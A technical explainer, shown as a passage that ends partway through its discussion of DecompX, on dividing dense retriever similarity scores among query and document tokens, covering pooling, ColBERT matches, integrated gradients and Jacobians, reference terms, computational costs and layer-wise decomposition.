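# Token-level attribution for dense retrieval scores: methods, tests and limits

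## How a dense retriever scores a document, and what an attribution divides

A dense retriever is a search model that turns a query and a document into vectors (lists of numbers) and ranks documents by how well their vectors match the query's. The match score is a single number, so it doesn't show whether a document came first because it treats the right subject or merely because it repeats a word from the query. Token-level attribution methods divide this score among the words of the two texts.

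Dense retrievers do a lot of everyday searching, increasingly for other software. In *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, Velev and Spitz (2026) list web search, recommender systems, AI agents and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers using documents the system has fetched, as uses. Microsoft's *Grounding at scale* describes dense retrieval as the "default access path" of Web IQ, a service that supplies web passages to AI systems, and says that the same infrastructure powers Copilot and ChatGPT. In these systems, a poorly chosen passage goes straight into the model's reasoning because no person screens the results first.

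### From text to score

The retriever first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. An encoder, a neural network built in layers, then revises these vectors. In every layer, each token's vector takes in some information from the vectors of other tokens. This mixing, called contextualisation, lets the same word end up with different vectors in different texts. *COIL* (2021) describes a retriever that compares only the vectors of identical words. In its example of a query about a government "cabinet", the word matched far more strongly in a document about government than in one about a cupboard.

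At this point the text still has one vector per token. Pooling turns them into a single vector for the whole text, its embedding. The most common way is to average:

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} d_j$$

where $d_1,\dots,d_n$ are the document's token vectors. Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, call this the most widely used technique for sentence embeddings. Other retrievers take the vector of one token and drop the rest. According to Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, models in the style of BERT (Google's 2018 language model, which draws on context in both directions) typically use averaging or a special token at the start of the text. Retrievers built on large language models typically use averaging or the last token. In those models a position can draw only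 on positions before it, so only the last one has the whole text behind it. Harrier, Microsoft's own embedding model, pools this way, and Microsoft (2026) gives it a capacity of 32,000 tokens per input. Whatever the score reflects about a document of that length has to pass through one vector of fixed size.

The retriever encodes the query and each document separately, so an operator can compute all the document embeddings in advance. The relevance score is usually a dot product (the sum of the coordinate-by-coordinate products of the two embeddings) or a cosine, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two embeddings' lengths.

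### An exact split, and where it stops

Suppose the query is "cheap flights", the document is "cheap airfare", and token vectors have only two coordinates, where BERT's have 768. The encoder gives the query (1, 0) for "cheap" and (0, 1) for "flights", and the document (1, 0) for "cheap" and (0.5, 0.5) for "airfare". Averaging gives a query embedding of (0.5, 0.5) and a document embedding of (0.75, 0.25), and their dot product is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5.

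The dot product of two averages equals the average of all the pairwise dot products:

$$\bar q \cdot \bar d = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} q_i \cdot d_j$$

with $m$ query tokens and $n$ document tokens. There are four pairs here, so each pair contributes a quarter of its own dot product. Set out with query tokens as rows and document tokens as columns, the contributions form an attribution matrix:

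| | "cheap" (document) | "airfare" (document) | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"cheap" (query)** | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| **"flights" (query)** | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| **Column total** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The score multiplies one embedding by the other, so no document word has a contribution independent of the query. If the query is changed to "flights" alone, the score falls to 0.25, all of it from "airfare", and the contribution of "cheap" drops from 0.25 to zero although the document is the same. This is why Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, argue that methods which credit single features are not enough for similarity models, and that an attribution has to go to pairs. A list of document words with their total contributions is still a legitimate summary for one fixed query, but it doesn't show which query words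 each document word matches. For the original query, "cheap" and "airfare" have equal totals, though "cheap" matches one query word and "airfare" matches both.

Cosine similarity divides every cell by the product of the two vectors' lengths. Here that product is about 0.559, so the score becomes about 0.894 and the 0.25 in the top left cell becomes about 0.447. The cells still sum to the score. But each length depends on all the tokens in its text, so adding a word to the document can rescale cells that don't involve that word.

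Velev and Spitz remark that a dense score, unlike that of a keyword system, "cannot be expressed as a sum of independent term-level contributions". The table looks like such a sum, but its cells are not independent, because they belong to vectors that the encoder has already mixed.

Suppose that "airfare" entered the encoder as (0, 1), a pure flight word, and that the encoder averaged this vector with that of its neighbour "cheap", giving the (0.5, 0.5) of the example. If we trace the score back to the input words, the table changes: the pair "cheap"–"cheap" now has 0.375, "flights"–"airfare" has 0.125, and the other two cells are zero. The score is still 0.5, but the match between "cheap" and "airfare" has disappeared, because it came entirely from the part of "cheap" that the encoder had mixed into the "airfare" vector.

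We could trace each word's share in this example because the blend was a fixed half and half. In a real encoder, the proportions depend on the words, and nonlinear steps come between the layers, so there is no agreed share to trace back. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) estimated how much mixing occurs in BERT by measuring how strongly each token's vector responds to small changes in each input token. A token's own input accounted for a median of 30.6% of that response after the first layer and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. In the last two layers, some other token was the largest contributor at 30% of positions. These percentages are themselves attributions, and they come from a BERT not trained for retrieval, so they are at best a rough guide to current models. In the same experiments, a simple linear map could recover the original word from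 93% of the final vectors, so a vector can evidently identify the word it started from even when most of its content came from other tokens.

The attributions also vary with depth. In *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) divided similarity scores among token pairs at several depths of one Siamese encoder, a model that processes both texts with the same network. At the output, 95% of the attributions were positive. At layer 11, one layer earlier, 38% were negative. In one example, the layer 11 attributions showed the word "poorly" counting against the match, as a reader would expect, but the output-level attributions did not.

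The easy split is no help, even as a first look, for a retriever that pools by taking the last token, because it assigns the whole score to the single cell that pairs the query's last token with the document's last token.

### What ColBERT makes visible

Another design does away with pooling. ColBERT, which Khattab and Zaharia (2020), in *ColBERT*, introduced, keeps every token vector of both texts, scales each to length one, and compares them only at the end, hence the name "late interaction". For each query token it finds the most similar document token, and it adds up these best matches:

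$$s(q,d) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j}\; q_i \cdot d_j$$

In the example, the best match for "cheap" is "cheap", with a similarity of 1, and the best match for "flights" is "airfare", with a similarity of about 0.71, so the total is about 1.71. The similarity between "cheap" and "airfare" does not count toward the score. *A model and package for German ColBERT* (2025) describes the rule as a soft form of keyword matching. If similarity were 1 for identical tokens and 0 for all others, the score would be the number of query tokens that occur in the document. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) points out that the index has to hold a vector for every token of every document, which increases storage.

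ColBERT's score is thus already divided into matches, each pairing a query token with one document token, so readers can see the matches without running a separate attribution method. These matches are between vectors that an encoder has contextualised. Opitz and colleagues warn that an alignment of such vectors is not an alignment of input tokens and can mislead someone who inspects it.

*A White Box Analysis of ColBERT* (Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant, 2020) reports cases of this in a slightly simplified ColBERT on 400 test queries. In the query "the symptoms of shingles", the word "of" mostly matched "shingles" in the documents. In "when did family feud come out?", the best match for "come" was a word not in the query 97% of the time, such as "july", "released" or "landing". These matches make sense if the vector for "come" represents the question about a release date. A display that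 links "come" to "july" shows a real term of the sum but doesn't explain why the two words match.

How far to trust such a line depends a lot on the word. Formal and colleagues found that the vectors of rare words point in much the same direction whatever the text, while those of common words vary with context, and that ColBERT relies more on exact matches for the rare ones. *ColBERTv2* (2021) reports a consistent result. It grouped nearly 600 million token vectors into clusters and concluded that the cluster centres summarise them precisely, which fits its hypothesis that context shifts a given sense of a word only slightly. A visible match is therefore decent evidence about a rare word like "hypertrophy" but shows very little for a common word like "of".

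ColBERT pads short queries with mask tokens, which are blank placeholders whose vectors the encoder fills in from the rest of the query. Their matches add to the score like those of any other token, although they do not start from a word. *Introducing Neural Bag of Whole-Words with ColBERTer* (2022) notes that it is hard to explain to users what each mask token stands for.

Missed documents are even harder to diagnose. *Diagnosable ColBERT* (Remy, 2026), a position paper on medical search, describes a hypothetical query for "bartonellosis" that misses a case report because the report uses only "CSD", the abbreviation for cat scratch disease. The matrix shows that the two terms have a weak similarity, but not whether the encoder failed on the disease name, the abbreviation or both. The remedy depends on which of these happened.

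### Terms for judging a division

An attribution is the amount of a score that a method assigns to a token or a pair of tokens. This amount depends on the method, because once an encoder has mixed information from different tokens, methods can divide the same score differently.

Completeness is the property that the attributions add up to the quantity a method sets out to explain. That quantity usually involves a comparison. To say that a word contributed 0.2 is to say that the score would differ by that much from some state in which the word contributed nothing, and a method has to specify that state. It does so with a reference input, an uninformative text that stands in for the real one. Möller and colleagues use a row of padding tokens, meaningless filler, as long as the text it replaces. With references $r_q$ and $r_d$ for the query and the document, their attributions, which extend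 a method named integrated gradients to two texts, add up to

$$s(q,d) - s(q,r_d) - s(r_q,d) + s(r_q,r_d)$$

If the reference scores zero against everything, the last three terms are zero and the total is the score itself. The four-cell table also used the zero vector as a reference, although this was not stated.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model actually responds to, as opposed to how sensible it looks. An attribution can be complete, meaning that its cells add up to the score, without being faithful. If each of the four cells in the example held 0.125, the table would still add up to 0.5, but it would credit "flights" with a match to "cheap" that the vectors do not contain. Möller and colleagues reason that because their attributions sum exactly to the prediction, they faithfully explain what the model treats as important. Two years later Opitz and colleagues,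 including Möller, wrote that no method has guaranteed faithfulness and that nobody should treat any of these explanations as the only true one. The later position is safer because an exact total does not show that the individual cells are right. Tests that change the text and measure the effect on the score can check the cells.

### Three questions about a result

People who ask for an explanation of a search result may want different things. The simplest request is for the reason behind one score, and an attribution matrix for one query and one document is one answer.

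Often, though, the person wants to know why one document ranked above another. Suppose a rival document, "cheap trips", has the vectors (1, 0) and (0.3, 0.3). It scores 0.4, against 0.5 for "cheap airfare". The largest cell in both tables is the match of "cheap" with "cheap", but it is 0.25 in each, so it does not affect the order. The gap of 0.1 comes entirely from "airfare", which scores 0.05 more than "trips" against each query word. In longer documents, the columns of the two tables no longer correspond, because the texts have different words. The rows still correspond because the query is shared, so we can explain the order by comparing row totals.

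The broadest attributions explain a whole ranking. Formal and colleagues deleted one query word's matches from ColBERT's sum, ranked up to 1,000 candidate documents again, and measured how well the new order agreed with the old, where 1 means no change. For "the symptoms of shingles", the agreement was 0.94 without "the", 0.93 without "of", 0.87 without "symptoms" and 0.88 without "shingles". Surprisingly, the name of the disease mattered no more than "symptoms". One explanation they consider for results of this kind is that most of the candidates contain the word, so it raises nearly all the scores together. Another is that a different query word carries the same meaning. Here "of", which mostly matched "shingles", was still in the sum, and its vector already contained information from "shingles" because the deletion came after encoding.

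## Attributing a score with gradients

A method has to follow each word's influence through every layer of the encoder to attribute the score to the input words rather than to the mixed output vectors. Gradients can do this because they measure how the final score responds to a small change in an input, regardless of the layers in between.

### From a gradient to integrated gradients

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes as that number changes and the others stay the same. In a linear model the slopes are the same everywhere, and an input's contribution is its slope times its value. The "cheap airfare" example was linear. With the half-and-half blend, the document embedding was 0.75 times the input vector for "cheap" plus 0.25 times the input vector for "airfare", so the slopes were 0.75 and 0.25.

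In a neural network, the slopes change from point to point, so the slope at the actual input can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. This function equals x from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero and attributes none of the output to x, although moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

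Their remedy, integrated gradients, uses the slopes along the whole way to the input. It starts from a reference input x′ and draws a straight path from there to the real input x. It computes the gradient at many points on the path and averages them. Finally it multiplies each average slope by the distance which that input number travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

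In the example, with 0 as the reference and 2 as the input, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full increase in F. For any number of inputs, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), which is the completeness property. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over N points, so the total is only approximately right until N is large enough.

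For a text, the input numbers are the coordinates of the tokens' starting vectors, and a token's attribution is the sum of its coordinates' attributions. The path passes through vectors that belong to no word, such as the one halfway between a padding token and "airfare", so some of the gradients are computed on inputs the encoder was never trained on.

The straight path is also a choice, and it matters whenever a score depends on two words appearing together. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which both start at 0 and end at 1 and 3. The first input is always the smaller one along the straight path, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. The Shapley–Shubik method gives each input half, because it switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over every possible order. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is somewhat subjective. They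 also argued that certain reasonable axioms single out integrated gradients, but later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes. That paper proves uniqueness again under other sets of axioms, within a class of methods. These are good arguments for the straight path, but the retriever itself doesn't require it.

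### Holding one text fixed

The simplest way to apply integrated gradients to a retriever is to hold one of the two texts fixed, so that the score depends only on the other. With the document fixed, the method divides s(q,d) − s(r_q,d) among the query tokens. A second run, with the query fixed, divides s(q,d) − s(q,r_d) among the document tokens.

Zhan, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Dense Retrieval as Mixture of Topics*, applied integrated gradients to the document, but to explain separate parts of its embedding rather than the score. Yüksel and Kamps (2025), in *Interpretability Analysis of Domain Adapted Dense Retrievers*, applied the method to the query and the document in turn, with padding tokens as the reference input. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, did the same with a different reference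 input. *Improving Neural Retrieval with Attribution-Guided Query Rewriting* (2026) averages the query tokens' attributions over the top-ranked documents.

If the references score near zero, each of the two lists accounts for the whole score, so adding them would count it twice. Neither list shows which query tokens pair with which document tokens.

### Two texts at once

Möller and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, extended integrated gradients to pairs of tokens. They start from the four-term difference of the previous section, which is easier to understand with brackets:

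$$[s(q,d) - s(r_q,d)] - [s(q,r_d) - s(r_q,r_d)]$$

The first bracket is the change in score when the real query replaces the reference query and the document is the real one. The second is the same change with the reference document. Their difference is the part of the change that requires both real texts.

Because the score is a dot product of embeddings, s(q,d) = e(q)·e(d), the four terms factor:

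$$[e(q) - e(r_q)]\cdot[e(d) - e(r_d)]$$

So the quantity to divide is the dot product of two displacements, each of which is the difference between a text's embedding and its reference's embedding. Integrated gradients can divide a displacement among the tokens of its text. The only change is that the output is now a vector, so instead of a list of slopes there is a table of them, called a Jacobian, with a row for each embedding coordinate and a column for each input coordinate. Averaging the Jacobian along the straight path gives the integrated Jacobian:

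$$(J_q)_{ki} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial e_k(x(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha, \qquad x(\alpha) = r_q + \alpha(q - r_q)$$

Completeness holds for every embedding coordinate, so e(q) − e(r_q) = J_q(q − r_q), and likewise for the document. Putting both into the factored expression gives

$$\sum_{i,j} (q - r_q)_i\,\big(J_q^{\top}J_d\big)_{ij}\,(d - r_d)_j$$

The matrix product in the middle runs over the embedding coordinates. For each one, it multiplies a query input's effect on that coordinate by a document input's effect on it, and adds up the products. Each term of the outer sum is the attribution for one pair of input coordinates. A ten-token query and a hundred-token document have about 590 million such pairs in a model of BERT's size. Summing the attributions over the 768 coordinates of each query token and each document token reduces them to a 10 × 100 attribution matrix.

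The paper derives this formula from a double integral over second derivatives. The integral splits into two separate ones because the query and document are encoded independently. It would not split for a cross-encoder, a ranking model that reads the query and document together.

Equivalently, each token can be given a vector that is its share of its text's displacement. A cell is then the dot product of one query token's share and one document token's share. In the running example with the blended "airfare" vector and zero references, the query's shares are (0.5, 0) for "cheap" and (0, 0.5) for "flights", and the document's are (0.75, 0) for "cheap" and (0, 0.25) for "airfare". The four dot products are 0.375, 0, 0 and 0.125, which match the table we got by tracing the blend by hand. The easy split in the first section also uses dot products, but it takes them between the encoder's output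 vectors, whereas the shares are attributed to the input tokens.

If the reference query's embedding is the zero vector, the matrix's column totals equal the one-sided attributions of the document tokens. The row totals correspond to the query tokens in the same way. The matrix therefore gives both sets of one-sided attributions, along with an attribution for each pair of query and document tokens.

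Möller and colleagues sorted the attributions of 1,000 sentence pairs by size. The largest 5% of cells added up to 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. Getting that deviation below 5 points required at least 78% of the cells. A display that highlights only the few strongest cells can therefore leave out much of what produced the score.

### Why the exact version needs a modified model

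For the matrix to sum to the score, the three terms that contain a reference must be zero. An input that the encoder maps to the zero vector would work as the reference, but one is hard to find. Möller and colleagues instead used a sequence of padding tokens as the reference and subtracted its embedding from that of the real text, which puts the reference at zero by construction.

The subtraction changes the scores. If c is the vector subtracted from both embeddings, then

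$$(x - c)\cdot(y - c) = x\cdot y - x\cdot c - c\cdot y + c\cdot c$$

and this generally differs from x·y. An encoder trained to give good scores with the original embeddings has to learn to give good scores with the shifted ones, which is why the exact version needs fine-tuning. The 2023 version also gave up cosine similarity, because the zero vector has no direction and cosine divides by its length. In Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2024), in *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers*, the same researchers brought cosine back. They point out that the numerical sum starts one step away from the reference and so never has to normalise the zero vector.

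They measured the cost on a standard test of sentence similarity, by how well the model's scores correlate with human ratings:

| Version of the model | Embeddings shifted | Fine-tuned on the task | Attributions | Rank correlation × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off the shelf | no | no | approximate | 83.4 |
| Tuned | no | yes | approximate | 87.8 |
| Exact, with cosine | yes | yes | exact | 87.5 |
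| Exact, with dot product (2023) | yes | yes | exact | 86.0 |

The second and third rows are the fair comparison because those two models had the same training. The shift lowered the score by 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The drop was larger for encoders that had not already learned to embed sentences. In the 2023 tests, a plain RoBERTa fell from 86.1 to 77.7.

These figures are for sentence similarity, so they don't measure how much ranking quality a search engine would lose from the shift. The exact method also explains the modified model's scores, so it can't give an exact account of why a different, deployed retriever ranked a document first. To get one, the operator would have to deploy the modified model and encode the whole collection again.

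### Unmodified models and the surplus in the matrix

The 2024 approximation computes the same matrix with an unmodified model and padding references, and the reference terms don't vanish. A padding row should resemble hardly any real text, so s(r_q,d) and s(q,r_d) should be close to zero. But two padding rows resemble each other, so s(r_q,r_d) is close to one. The matrix entries therefore sum to roughly the score plus one.

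Möller and colleagues print the terms for one pair of sentences, about a dog running after a cat in a garden and a kitten chased by a dog in a yard. The tuned but unshifted model gives the pair a score of 0.703. The similarities to the references are 0.030 and 0.051, and the reference term is 0.987. The matrix therefore divides

$$0.703 - 0.030 - 0.051 + 0.987 = 1.609$$

which is more than twice the score.

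The matrix's total exceeds the score of 0.703 by 0.906, and nothing shows how much of that surplus is in any one cell. We therefore can't say that a cell holding 0.10 contributes 14% of the score, or 6% by dividing by the matrix's total instead. Scaling the whole matrix down to 0.703 doesn't solve this, because it assumes that each cell holds the surplus in proportion to its size.

The factored form shows that each cell measures how far the two tokens move their texts' embeddings in the same direction, starting from padding. The matrix for two unrelated sentences with a score of zero still adds up to about one, because both embeddings have moved away from nearly the same starting point. Some of the positive cells in such a matrix reflect only that both texts are real sentences.

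The surplus also affects comparisons between documents. If two documents of equal length are scored against the same query, their padding references are identical, so s(q,r_d) and s(r_q,r_d) cancel when we subtract one matrix total from the other. Each document's similarity to the padding query does not cancel. If that similarity is 0.05 for one document and −0.05 for the other, the difference between the totals is off by 0.1, which could easily be more than the difference between the scores.

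For the off-the-shelf sentence model, 85.8% of the similarities between a test sentence and its reference were within 0.1 of zero, and 6.7% of the reference terms were below 0.9. The assumptions therefore usually hold, but a substantial minority of pairs break them. Users of the method should report the three reference terms for each pair next to the matrix, since computing them takes almost no time.

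In both versions, a negative cell may reflect a mismatch, or it may only offset positive cells elsewhere that are too large. Even in the exact model, the positive cells sometimes add up to more than 1, the highest possible cosine, and negative cells then have to bring the total back down. In the off-the-shelf model, the positive cells exceeded the corresponding limit of 2 much more often.

### How far the two versions agree

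Möller and colleagues measured how much the surplus distorts the attributions by comparing the exact model's matrices with those of its unshifted version on the whole similarity test set. At layer 11, the second-to-last, the rank correlation between the two sets of cells rose steadily with sentence similarity, reaching 0.81 for pairs scoring above 0.75. The two versions did not agree for very dissimilar sentences. This fits the arithmetic above, because the surplus is larger relative to the score when the score is low.

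Agreement also fell at layers closer to the input. For pairs scoring above 0.5, the rank correlation was 0.60 at layer 10 and 0.40 at layer 9. Rank correlation gives the many tiny cells as much weight as the few large ones, so the authors also compared the ten strongest cells. The average overlap (shared cells divided by all the cells on either list) was 0.83 at layer 11 and 0.60 at layer 8, which means the lists shared about nine cells at layer 11 and seven or eight at layer 8.

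Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the two models rather than from the approximation. They were trained the same way but ended up with different weights, so they may match some words differently. The figures are a rough guide to how much a user can rely on the approximate matrix. It is quite reliable for the strongest pairs between two similar texts in the last layers, and much less reliable for the order of the weaker pairs. The thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75 are specific to this model, and another retriever's scores for relevant documents may fall in a different range.

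### Choosing a layer and a number of steps

The method can also treat the token vectors after any layer as its input, instead of the words, and divide the score among those vectors. Later layers are easier to handle because less of the network lies between them and the score.

In a 12-layer sentence encoder built on MPNet, a language model similar to BERT, 50 steps brought the average error at layer 9 down to 0.005, while layer 7 needed 1,000 steps to reach 0.002. For shallower layers, the error had not started to converge at 2,500 steps, the most that Möller and colleagues' hardware allowed. But in an equally deep model based on RoBERTa, the errors at all layers were converging by 2,500 steps, and the average error at the input was 0.01. The researchers conclude that the errors are highly specific to the model.

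Randl and colleagues found much faster convergence at the input for two actual retrievers, DRAGON with 110 million parameters and Arctic Embed 2 with 568 million. They computed one-sided attributions with padding references and divided each total by its correct value. With 100 steps, the average ratio was between 0.94 and 0.99. With ten steps, it was 0.84 for DRAGON's queries, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 1.99, so individual totals must have been far from correct. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, and these ratios are not directly comparable with the absolute errors above. Still, they suggest that attributing to the input words is computationally practical for some retrievers.

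The user can check convergence for every pair by comparing the matrix total with the four-term difference. The total can be correct even when individual cells are wrong, so a stricter check is to double the number of steps and see whether the cells change. Spacing the steps unevenly can also help. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) mentions a refinement that puts most of the points where the model's decision changes.

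Choosing a layer involves a trade-off. In the late layers, the approximation converges quickly and works best, but contextualisation has weakened the link between a vector and its word. In the early layers that link is stronger, but the attributions take more computation and, for an unmodified model, are less certain. Möller and colleagues mostly used layer 9 for their 2024 analyses, which included negation and the influence of particular words. They considered it informative and still computationally manageable. For an unmodified model, though, the rank correlation of 0.40 at that layer is a reason to look only at the strongest cells. It would also be sensible to compute attributions at a second layer and distrust any match that appears in only one of the two.

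### Choosing a reference

What counts as an uninformative reference depends on the model. For a model that outputs a probability of relevance, *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* requires an input that the model rates as equally likely to be relevant or non-relevant. A dense retriever's score has no such midpoint, so the reference usually has to score near zero against any text.

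Several inputs come close to this, and they give different attributions. Randl and colleagues compared four on 200 queries with five passages each. They masked the document's tokens one at a time, first from the highest attribution to the lowest and then in reverse. If the attributions are good, the score should drop early in the first case and late in the second, so a larger area between the two score curves is better.

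| Reference | DRAGON | Arctic Embed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vectors | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Mask token | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Padding token | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Unknown-word token | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The unknown-word token, which normally replaces words outside the model's vocabulary, did best for both retrievers. Randl and colleagues argue that this is because padding marks empty space beyond the end of a text, while an unknown word marks a place where some meaning belongs. They present this as a correction to Sundararajan and colleagues (2017), who actually suggested the zero vector for text, not padding.

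The result is a good reason to try the unknown-word token first for one-sided attributions. The test did not cover pair matrices, so it is less clear what the result means for them. A masking test also has to replace each masked word with something, and the choice of replacement may favour one reference over another. Anyone who changes the reference for a pair matrix has to measure the three reference terms again, because a row of unknown words may not score as close to zero against real texts as a row of padding does.

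### What it costs

One-sided attribution takes little compute. The score is a single number, so each step needs one forward pass through the encoder and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Using 100 steps for the query and 100 for the document requires 200 backward passes.

Computing the pair matrix requires the slopes of every embedding coordinate. Opitz and colleagues count two backward passes per embedding dimension, one for each text, and each step repeats them. With 768 dimensions, one query and one document take 76,800 backward passes at 50 steps and about 1.5 million at 1,000 steps. The steps don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor can run many at once. Starting from a later layer makes each backward pass shorter.

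The memory needed for the integrated Jacobian grows with the embedding dimension times the size of the input. For a hundred-token document in a model of BERT's size, the Jacobian has about 59 million entries, which take about 240 megabytes at four bytes each. A document of 32,000 tokens, the maximum for Microsoft's Harrier, would need about 75 gigabytes even at BERT's width.

Two properties of the formula can reduce the computation required. The document's integrated Jacobian doesn't depend on the query, so a user explaining many queries against the same document needs to compute it only once. Also, computing the token matrix requires only each token's share of the displacement, not the full Jacobian. Forward-mode differentiation, which multiplies a Jacobian by a vector without building the Jacobian, can compute these shares with one pass per token at each step. For a ten-token query, that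 is ten passes per step instead of 768.

### Larger and decoder-based models

The derivation requires only that the two encoders be differentiable and independent of each other, so they can be different networks. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, use this to attribute the scores of unmodified CLIP models, which match images with captions, to pairs of caption words and image regions. They use a black image and a row of padding tokens as references, and compute attributions at the second-last layer of each encoder with 50 steps. They assume that, because the two references go through different encoders, all three reference terms are near zero, including the one that was near one for sentence pairs. If so, the matrix adds up to roughly the score itself.

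In their tests, deleting the image regions with the highest attributions lowered the score faster than deleting those chosen by any of the four other methods. For captions, the advantage was smaller, and in one of the two models a method that fits a simple approximation around each prediction did slightly better.

Many retrievers also have separate encoders for queries and documents. For these, the reference term could be near one, as in the sentence models, or near zero, as in CLIP, depending on how the two encoders learned to handle padding. The term has to be measured before anyone interprets the total.

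There is less evidence for retrievers built on large language models. The largest retriever in Randl and colleagues' tests, Arctic Embed 2, is a BERT-style encoder, and its attributions are one-sided. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) applies gradient-based attribution to decoder (left-to-right) language models, and two of its variants significantly outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. But it explains the model's next-word prediction, which involves one text rather than a comparison between two embeddings.

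Integrated Jacobians can in principle be applied to a decoder that takes the last token's vector as its embedding. Attribution would have to start below the output layer, where the last token would otherwise receive all the credit. With 4,096 dimensions, both in the embedding and per token, the full Jacobian of a 500-token document has about 8.4 billion entries, which take up 34 gigabytes at four bytes each. The number of integration steps needed is harder to predict. In a comparison of two encoders of equal depth, the sums for one were converging at every layer, while those for the other had not begun to converge in the shallower layers. A figure like 50 steps for layer 9 therefore can't be assumed to hold for a much deeper network.

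## Attributing a score by tracing it through the layers

Integrated Jacobians require many runs of the encoder, on inputs that lie between padding and the real text. The methods DecompX and BiLRP use only the run that produced the score. Both hold fixed the proportions in which the encoder mixed its tokens during that run, and trace how much of the final vectors came from each input token. We did the same by hand for "cheap airfare", where the proportions were half and half.

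At every layer, the vector at position $i$ is a sum of shares, one from each input token $k$:

$$x_i = \sum_{k} x_{i\leftarrow k}$$

Before the first layer, each token's vector consists entirely of that token's own share. Each later step changes the vectors, and the method has to update the shares so that they add up to the new vectors. A linear step only multiplies vectors by constants and adds them, so the method can apply it to each share separately. Nonlinear steps require a rule for updating the shares, and methods of this kind differ in the rule they use. After the last layer, the dot products between the two texts' shares form the attribution matrix, as they did with integrated Jacobians.

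### DecompX, one component at a time

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) developed *DecompX* for BERT-style text classifiers. Each layer of such a model consists mainly of attention, which mixes information between positions, and a small feed-forward network, which processes each position separately.

In attention, every position gives a weight to each position in the text and collects their vectors in those proportions. Several sets of weights, called heads, work in parallel:

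$$z_i = \sum_{h}\sum_{j} \alpha^h_{ij}\, x_j W^h + b$$

Here $\alpha^h_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ in head $h$, $W^h$ is a trained matrix, and $b$ is a bias, a constant vector learned in training. The weights depend on the tokens, so the step is not linear. DecompX makes it linear by holding the weights at the values they had in this run. Token $k$'s share of the result, before the bias, is then

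$$z_{i\leftarrow k} = \sum_{h}\sum_{j} \alpha^h_{ij}\, x_{j\leftarrow k} W^h$$

Token $k$ can contribute to position $i$ directly, or through another position $j$ that received some of its contribution in an earlier layer. The sum over $j$ includes both routes. Earlier methods reduced each layer's mixing to one number per pair of positions and multiplied these numbers through the layers, which discards the direction of the vectors. These methods could show that a token mattered, but not whether it counted for or against the result.

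A residual connection then adds the layer's input to the attention output, and DecompX simply adds the two sets of shares.

The next step, layer normalisation, subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a trained scale and bias. Subtracting the mean is linear, so it can be done to each share separately. Dividing by the standard deviation is not linear, and DecompX divides every share by the standard deviation of the whole vector. Suppose the vector (4, 0) consists of the shares (3, 1) and (1, −1). Its mean and standard deviation are both 2, so it normalises to (1, −1), and each share becomes (0.5, −0.5). The new shares add up correctly, but either original share alone would also have normalised to (1, −1). Removing one of the two tokens at this point would therefore leave the normalised vector unchanged, although each receives half the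 credit.

The biases belong to no token. DecompX can leave them out, but then the shares no longer add up to the vector, so the standard version distributes each bias among the tokens with the weights

$$\omega_k = \frac{|b\cdot z_{i\leftarrow k}|}{\sum_{k'} |b\cdot z_{i\leftarrow k'}|}$$

If the bias is (1, 0) and the shares are (3, 0) and (−1, 2), the first token receives three quarters of the bias and the second a quarter, even though the second share points away from the bias. Modarressi and colleagues argue that a bias most affects the shares that are long and closely aligned with it, and that a share of zero should receive none of it. They chose the rule after preliminary tests and accept that others are possible.

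The feed-forward network multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies an activation function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix. Only the activation function is a problem. DecompX replaces it with a straight line that runs from the origin through the point where the function actually was, so the slope is the output divided by the input:

$$\theta = \frac{f(x)}{x}$$

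Suppose one token contributes 3 to the input of a ReLU neuron and another contributes −2. The input is 1, so the output and slope are both 1, and the contributions pass through unchanged. If the contributions are 2 and −3 instead, the input is −1, so the output and slope are both 0, and both contributions become 0.

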